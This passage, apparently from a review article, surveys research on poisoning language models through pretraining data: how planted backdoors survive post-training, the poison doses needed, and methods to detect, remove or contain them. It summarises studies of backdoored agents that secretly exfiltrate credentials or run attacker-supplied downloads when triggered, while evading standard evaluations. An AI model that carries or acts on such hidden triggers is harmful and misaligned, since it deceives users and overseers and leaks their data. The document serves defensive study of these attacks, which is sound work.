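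In Uyghur, by contrast, state media supplied 17.8% of the pages, and more than half of that came from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues also showed that models changed their answers about territorial disputes when they retrieved a country's state media. That experiment tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show how training on the same articles would affect a model.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from a model's training data, partly because of the Pravda network. The precaution makes sense given how easily web text gets into training data, but it isn't evidence that any model learned the network's claims. No one seems to have publicly traced an instruction planted on a web page into the weights of a commercial model. Outsiders would struggle to do so because the companies that make these models don't publish their training data.

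## Whether planted backdoors survive later training

A page planted in a pretraining corpus influences the model before post-training begins, so it has a lasting effect only if post-training doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs that each contain a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Researchers call training clean when none of the material comes from an attacker.

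### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor alone

Suppose a model recommends Alder kettles whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and otherwise answers normally. Ordinary training examples don't contain the phrase, so the model handles them normally and the training has no error to correct. The backdoor could therefore survive.

Clean training can still affect a backdoor by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the planted behaviour after the trigger. Let g_b and g_c be the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each loss fastest. One step of clean training moves the weights by −ηg_c, where η is the step size, so to a first approximation

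L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c).

If the product g_b · g_c is close to zero, the step barely affects the backdoor. If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor without any examples of the trigger, but only as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of analysis in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* to explain why some backdoors survive, and find that a backdoor's initial strength also matters.

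Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can also help a model learn a backdoor, rather than simply diluting the poisoned ones. A model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, because nothing in them shows which feature goes with the bad behaviour. When the researchers mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the model could identify the trigger by comparison. They added the clean data alongside the poisoned data, not after it, so the result doesn't show that later training strengthens a backdoor.

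### Two studies from 2024

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of backdoors that outlast safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger was present, in one case by writing code with security holes. The backdoors survived the standard safety training that followed, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

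The researchers installed these backdoors by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data. Their study therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it does not show that text from the web could create one.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested poisoning through web content by planting the poison in pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 100 billion tokens of text. In each of four attacks, the attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave the models supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

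| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private text in it | Yes | Persisted; all but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour one product over another, or state a false comparison as fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

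The gibberish backdoor also persisted when Zhang and colleagues cut the planted share to 0.001%. They counted an effect as persistent if the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean one, so a persistent effect can be a fairly small bias.

The failure of the third attack fits the earlier explanation. Safety fine-tuning contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it trains the model against the planted behaviour even though the trigger never appears. Post-training contains hardly any examples of how to respond to a meaningless string. But the models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. They often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the poison had changed them in some way.

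### A near-constant number of documents

Poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data becomes impractical as training sets grow, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model.

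The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 already means a clear loss of quality. At every model size, 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, while the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

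Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The researchers measured the gibberish right after pretraining, so the figure of 250 applies to creating a simple backdoor, not to having one survive in a finished assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that attackers would still have to design attacks that resist post-training.

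### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues also measured how a language-switching backdoor fades in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They poisoned the model until it switched language almost every time, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each doubling of that amount removed about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling removed 5 points, a fall of 50 points would take about 1,000 times as much clean training as the first 5 points did.

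That run continued for only about 1,000 steps after the poisoning, which is too short to establish whether the pattern would hold over a full training run. In a separate comparison, three backdoors that started with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds, and one that initially dropped faster than another later had the higher success rate of the two. A backdoor's success rate immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

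Clean pretraining also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further clean pretraining soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A developer would then be less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When they spread the poison evenly through a similar amount of clean data, the backdoor still worked well. Post-training always comes after any poisoning in pretraining, so in this respect the order helps the developer.

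In another test, the researchers trained poisoned models on examples that answered German questions in English, the opposite of the planted switch to German. None of the examples contained the trigger. About 100 of them reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples that oppose it so exactly, but safety training may do so by chance if it already covers the planted behaviour.

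### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Developers often build agents on another company's model. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Zhan and colleagues studied whether a backdoor in such a model would survive the developer's own training. They planted a backdoor in each of three coding models, so that the model would send private credentials to an outsider when the code contained a trigger. They then trained the models on clean programming tasks, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered cases in which the model issued the malicious command.

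| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, but reinforcement learning had almost no effect on what remained. The reward depended on fixing software problems, and none of the practice tasks contained the trigger, so a model that didn't issue the malicious command during practice lost no reward for it. In a harder test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the rate at which the 30-billion-parameter model issued the command rose from 6% to 12%, though this was a difference of only six cases.

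The largest model lost most of its coding ability when the researchers inserted the backdoor. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before the insertion, 6.7% afterwards and 4.7% at the end of training. A buyer who compared it with similar models would probably have rejected it. A buyer might more easily miss the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, because its score rose from 4.3% to 9% during the clean training while the backdoor remained.

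### From planted web text to an agent's commands

The studies above either planted text in pretraining and measured what a chatbot wrote, or gave an agent its backdoor by fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead followed planted text from a pretraining corpus to an agent's actions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and then turned them into agents that write commands for a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was writing a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

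Post-training used only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, and half of the main set covered command-line work. This was followed by training on about 9,400 preference pairs about safety and reinforcement learning on 200 practice tasks.

The researchers tested two types of trigger. An unusual string has to reach the agent through something it reads, such as a web page. An ordinary string can occur naturally in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training. The agent tried each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one try contained the malicious command, and the share of all tries that did. Both were measured after the last stage of training, for a corpus with 0.1% poison, and are averages of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

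| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Unusual string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 0.1% (0–0.2) |
| Unusual string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0–1.1) |
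| Unusual string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, so the poison clearly caused the effect. Poisoned and clean models performed about equally well on standard tests, so their scores would give a developer no reason to suspect poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean models 58.3%.

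These results don't show the gradual weakening that Zhan and colleagues found. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the backdoor with the ordinary trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the planted association usable. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

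### Reading the 32-try figure

In the strongest run with the unusual trigger, 3.96% of single tries succeeded, and 20% of prompts had at least one success in 32 tries. If the tries were independent, the earlier formula for repeated sessions would put that second figure at about 73%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts. On the prompts that worked at all, the command appeared in about a fifth of the tries.

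The 32-try figure matters for an attacker who can wait for many agents to meet the trigger and needs only one of them to fail. The last column shows the risk of a single encounter. For an agent that reads a hostile web page containing the unusual trigger, that risk was 1.8% in the largest model, averaged over the three runs. It was about 50% for the ordinary trigger.

### Smaller doses

The planted 0.1% of the corpus is roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, but could do only one training run for each. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the unusual trigger, the 32-try rate was 20.0% with 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005% of the corpus). With 2,500 documents, 14 of 1,000 prompts worked at least once in 32 tries, but only 0.07% of single tries worked. The same prompts never worked without the trigger, so the effect is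 probably real, but one run can't establish its size.

With 250 documents, the rate was zero at all three model sizes. This is consistent with the result of Souly and colleagues, because producing gibberish is much simpler than producing a particular command, and they measured it before post-training. By the earlier estimate for comment sections, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to plant even 2,500 documents.

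One of these runs doesn't fit the trend with size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 planted documents had a 32-try rate of 20.8%, against 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same number. The smaller model trained on less text, so planted documents made up 0.025% of its corpus instead of 0.01%. But its rate was also higher than those of all three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with about ten times as many planted documents, which ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Chance differences between training runs can evidently matter more than a tenfold change in the number of planted documents.

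### A brand preference that faded

After studying how comments enter training data, Graf and colleagues tested a preference for one brand over another, with no trigger, which is closer to the kettle example. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and planted short passages favouring one of two competing brands. They then fine-tuned the models on clean safety and chat examples.

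To measure the preference, the researchers gave each model 20 new questions about the two brands. They compared the probability the model assigned to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how far the poison raised this score above that of a clean model of the same size when 0.1% of the training tokens came from the attacker. The figures are averages over three pairs of brands, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

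| Model size | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The largest model would favour a planted brand in 19 more of every 100 comparisons after pretraining, but in only about three more after fine-tuning. The remaining effect might not change any recommendation a shopper sees, because the test compared the likelihoods of prepared answers rather than asking the model to write its own.

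Using 100 times less poison hardly changed the shift that remained in the largest model after fine-tuning. The remaining shift was 2.3 points with 0.001% poison, 3.3 with 0.01% and 2.6 with 0.1%. Differences this small may be mostly noise, since the test used three pairs of brands with 20 questions each.

Before fine-tuning, by contrast, the lowest dose had more effect on larger models. The shift rose from 3.0 points at 65 million parameters to 11.2 at 1.3 billion. This would be expected if the absolute amount of poison matters, since the larger models were trained on more text. At 0.001%, the smallest model's training data contained about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest model's about 520,000.

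### Why larger models kept more in one study and less in another

Hu and colleagues found that planted behaviour was stronger in larger models after clean training, but Graf and colleagues found that it was weaker. The other studies that compared model sizes after clean training don't resolve this disagreement.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Where the poison entered | Trigger | Effect in larger models after clean training |
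|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Several Claude-family models | Fine-tuning | Yes | Stronger |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | In three of four attacks | Stronger for repeating prompts, otherwise no clear pattern |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Fine-tuning | Yes | No clear pattern |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining | Yes | Stronger |
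| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Pretraining | No | Weaker |

The most natural explanation for the opposite trends is that only one of the behaviours depends on a trigger. Clean chat examples include many ordinary questions that ask for a judgement, so they can teach a model to give more balanced answers, which would weaken an always-active preference. But they don't include the hidden trigger. If larger models also learn more from the same fine-tuning examples, they would lose more of an always-active preference but not necessarily more of a triggered behaviour.

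Other results complicate this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences that needed no trigger persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while the triggered backdoor for harmful requests did not. Graf and colleagues took their three brand pairs from that study, so the choice of brands can't explain why the two studies' results differ. But the findings may be compatible, because a shift of two or three points could count as persistence under the looser standard.

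*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found an effect that lasted without a trigger. The researchers varied how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI their models read in pretraining, then gave them all identical post-training. In one test, a model that had read extra text about good behaviour gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on unfiltered text. But a model that had read extra text about bad behaviour also ended up better than the unfiltered one, so the lasting effect of pretraining can differ from what the text would suggest. These were broad tendencies shaped by large amounts of text, and a preference for one brand may behave differently.

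Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because the two size ranges overlap. Between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the average 32-try rate for the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9%. At 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the brand preference had nearly disappeared.

The different measures make the numbers hard to compare, but they don't seem to reverse either trend. Allowing 32 tries raises every success rate, but the single-try rate also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Larger models didn't start from a stronger preference that would distort the share retained, since the starting shift at 0.1% was about the same at every size. The number of points left after fine-tuning also fell with size. The command-line study has no comparable starting point because its models couldn't yet show the behaviour properly after pretraining.

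The form of the planted documents had a large effect in one study and little in the other. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary prose with imitation conversations. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, prose reached the 92.7% shown in the table, while conversations reached only 3.2%. Even so, the conversations worked better in the largest model than in the smaller ones. Graf and colleagues tested passages formatted as a labelled conversation, as questions and answers, and without labels. In all three forms, the preference faded more in larger models, and the unlabelled passages left no measurable preference in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

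The form of the text therefore affects how much survives, but it doesn't explain why size had opposite effects. The brand experiments also drew their planted text from only 40 passages for each pair of brands, while the command-line experiments used a large collection of different documents.

The fine-tuning also differed. Half of the main fine-tuning set for the command-line agents consisted of command-line work, which taught the models the skill the backdoor needed. The brand experiments used general chat and safety examples, which don't specifically train a model to keep a preference between two brands.

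Of these explanations, the trigger seems most likely to matter, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger in models of several sizes and then give them all the same post-training.

### What small models can show about large ones

The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the comparison at that size ended before post-training. The longest test, from web text to a working agent, used models of up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues say that frontier models, the most capable ones in use, are orders of magnitude larger, and expect them to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with size and showed no sign of levelling off. That forecast is weakly supported, since it relies on three model sizes with wide variation between runs. Extending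 the brand results in the same way would suggest that large models keep almost nothing, with no better support.

*Sleeper Agents* and the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo both involved companies' own models, but in both the researchers added the backdoor by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small part of the weights, which could make a backdoor easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining.

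It is also unclear how many planted documents an attacker would need in a larger training corpus. Suppose a frontier model trains on 10 trillion tokens, 100 times as many as the command-line agents did. If survival depends on the number of planted documents, 2,500 might still have a slight effect. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the attacker would need 250,000 for the same effect, and about 50 million to match the 0.1% dose. Souly and colleagues found that creating a simple backdoor depends on the number of documents, but no one has shown that this also holds for a harmful action that must survive post-training.

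Large companies also train their models differently after pretraining. Many add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. Hu and colleagues used only 200 practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues used 1,600 for their coding agents. Much longer training on more varied tasks might weaken a backdoor further. But more training on similar tasks might change little, because a reward can only discourage behaviour that appears during practice.

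Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers measure survival directly by planting harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs and checking which ones still work after all training is finished. Developers could also use a different amount of text for each backdoor to find out how much one needs to survive at that scale.

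## Finding and removing backdoors in trained models

A developer can check a memory store entry by entry, but a model's weights don't hold a planted instruction as a separate entry. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for where a backdoor sits in Gaperon, a family of open English-French models whose makers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A trigger phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. Between three and six attention heads (components that pass information between words) were among the ten most important both for the trigger and for the model's ordinary choice of language. Removing these shared heads would probably damage the model's normal French too.

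Ordinary capability tests may not reveal a backdoor, as with the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of matched clean models' accuracy. Accuracy on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%, up or down depending on the backdoor. But someone who downloads a finished model usually has no matched clean model to compare it with.

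### Checking the data before training

A developer can delete a planted document before training, but Graf and colleagues note that fixing the problem afterwards may mean training a new model from scratch.

Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. They expect filters to need near-perfect detection, because so little poisoned text is enough. But in their own tests with the unusual trigger, the backdoor almost disappeared in the largest model when they planted a tenth as many documents, so a filter that caught 90% of the documents might have prevented most of the effect. They tested each smaller number of documents only once, though, and never with the ordinary trigger. Catching 90% could also be hard when the planted documents are ordinary prose.

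If someone discovers a planted page after training, a developer with records of each model's training documents can look up which models trained on it. The records don't show whether those models learned anything from the page, and identifying the models doesn't change their weights.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 searches a finished model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. It works in four steps:

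1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples here, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
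4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a detection.

In the main test, 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance (0.8^13) of seeing none. A company screening thousands of downloaded models would need a larger test.

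The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of the five, the trigger the scanner found worked but didn't resemble the original. On the 12 models based on Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner called BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, which requires the user to specify the planted behaviour. All three only detect backdoors, so the user must still reject a flagged model or try to repair it.

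Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on backdoors that came from fine-tuning. In a pretraining corpus, the poison is mixed with far more other text, so the model may reproduce it less readily. The scanner also benefits from imprecise backdoors, because part of a trigger is often enough to set one off. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining soon makes a backdoor more precise, which would reduce that advantage. Triggers that are themes instead of fixed phrases may be harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a model whose backdoor responded to a particular attitude towards a series of novels.

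Knowing the planted behaviour doesn't necessarily make the trigger easy to find. Hughes and colleagues tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on their backdoored models, and the real trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This tests whether a defender would recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Searching three-token phrases from the same list would mean trying about 14 trillion candidates. The researchers also searched for triggers with automated optimisation, which never recovered the real one and instead found text that made the model misbehave for unrelated reasons.

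Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the bad action, and looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a date. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at ICML 2026, instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Activation probes, which can detect hostile documents, can also detect a backdoor as it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes from 2024 that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that didn't include the trigger. But probes detect the backdoor only when the trigger is present, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in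 use than for inspecting it beforehand.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a way to check a model for backdoors in advance. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ. The ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the imitating model never learns it, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

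The researchers scored the top ten groups for relevance to the backdoor, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The ranking would give an investigator a short list of suspicious subjects, but it wouldn't establish that a model has a backdoor, since some group always comes first even in a clean model. The researchers also added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. All eight backdoors came from training after pretraining. If a backdoor came from web text, the supposedly clean public model might have learned it from the same pages, which would shrink the difference between the two models.

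Two studies of Gaperon tested methods that examine a model's internals on backdoors from pretraining. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the later middle layers, probes trained to recognise French classified the text as English, although the model was about to switch to French. The signal was still present in another form, since disrupting it at any layer prevented the switch. A probe that looks for signs of the planted behaviour could therefore miss it until just before the behaviour appears. Disrupting the signal also harmed the model's other abilities.

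In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of separate features. When they knew the trigger, they could find single features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Many of these did not affect what the model wrote, but others did, and switching off a selected set cut the rate of French output, the backdoor's effect, from 82% to 3%. This suppresses the backdoor only while the autoencoder is running, because the model's weights are unchanged.

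Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an investigator who doesn't know it. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, the best features scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at one layer, but only 0.17 for French at a later layer. The researchers still used the real trigger to pick out these features, and an investigator without it would have to choose from tens of thousands.

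### Removing a backdoor by further training

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor by training the model to respond normally when the trigger is present. If the trigger is unknown, the developer can remove a different backdoor whose trigger is known, in the hope that this also removes the hidden one. If the model has no other known backdoor, the developer first plants a harmless one.

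Three studies from 2026 tested this idea: Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues' *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*; Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues' *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*; and Huang, Puri and colleagues' *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

| Study | Models | Where the hidden backdoors came from | What the defender knows about the attack | Effect on the hidden backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
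| Bouger and colleagues | Six models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Pretraining or continued pretraining | Nothing | Some disappeared; fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Mainly Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, 7 to 8 billion | Fine-tuning | The goal, but not the trigger | Success rate fell substantially |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent | Fine-tuning | Nothing | Success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |

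Bouger and colleagues provide the best evidence on pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, unlearning either of the original language-switching backdoors also removed the other. The researchers later added a backdoor that made the model write in lower case, and unlearning it weakened both original backdoors. A control run on clean text alone had no effect, but it used only about 84 million tokens, too little to show much about longer clean training.

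The result may not apply to every attack. All the triggers that Bouger and colleagues added were three uncommon words in a row, so the model may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. Backdoors that produced one fixed sentence also resisted removal when the model unlearned other kinds. The malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted is fixed text too, so it may be similarly hard to remove.

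Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging for fixed actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the old trigger set off the new behaviour, so a defender who planted a harmful behaviour would have made matters worse. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the remaining originals. When the model began with two to four hidden backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning still brought their success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

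These figures measure only behaviour. In one repaired model, the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers. It is therefore safer to describe the backdoors as suppressed than as removed, and the experiments don't show whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

Removing parts of the network is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues deleted half the attention heads in their models. This cut the success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals from 21% to 10%, but it lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. After they deleted 90% of the network, backdoors that made answers hostile in tone worked more often than before, and the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

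Ordinary post-training removes some backdoors, including the ones that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining. For a backdoor that lasts, the surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch on a clean corpus. But the developer then has to pay for pretraining again, and must be able to identify the planted documents, or the new model will be trained on them too.

### Limiting what the agent can do

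A developer who can't remove a backdoor from a model's weights can still give the agent only the access its task requires, a practice called least privilege. Hu and colleagues built agents that learned to download and run a program. Software that blocks unknown downloads, or asks the user first, would stop that attack whatever the trigger was. Hu and colleagues consider such controls more practical than guaranteeing clean data.

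Controls have to examine the agent's tool calls. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which agents behaved normally until a chosen year and then sent out credentials alongside their legitimate work. They sent the credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never told the user. Standard alignment tests didn't reveal the backdoor, but monitoring the tool calls did.

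Limiting what an agent can do leaves the backdoor in the model, and it may work for another company that runs the same model with fewer restrictions. Limits also do little when the harm lies in something the agent is allowed to do. A shopping assistant must be able to recommend kettles, so a planted preference for Alder kettles would not break any rule. Similarly, a coding agent needs permission to write code, so limits would do little to stop it from writing insecure code.

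### What a successor model inherits

Replacing a model may not remove its backdoor, because a new model trained on the same corpus will probably learn it again. When Hu and colleagues trained their largest model three times with the ordinary trigger, it learned the backdoor every time, but the strength varied, so a replacement's backdoor may be stronger or weaker than the original's. Having a language model rewrite the corpus before retraining would remove many exact triggers but leave most planted product claims in place.

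A model built from the old weights inherits any backdoor they contain. Further training may weaken the backdoor, but some of the backdoor behaviour remained in the coding models that Zhan and colleagues tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the high cost of training encourages companies to reuse models, so one compromised model can affect many others.

The risk is less clear when a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an older one (the teacher). Boisvert and colleagues showed that a student can learn a malicious action from a teacher's records, but their teacher had no backdoor and was following instructions on hostile pages. A backdoored teacher would answer most prompts normally, so its records might contain few or no examples of the planted behaviour. An ordinary trigger could still appear in real users' requests, but the developer might then notice a strange command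 in the records and remove it. A preference for Alder that needs no trigger would affect many more of the teacher's answers, and each one would look like a normal recommendation.
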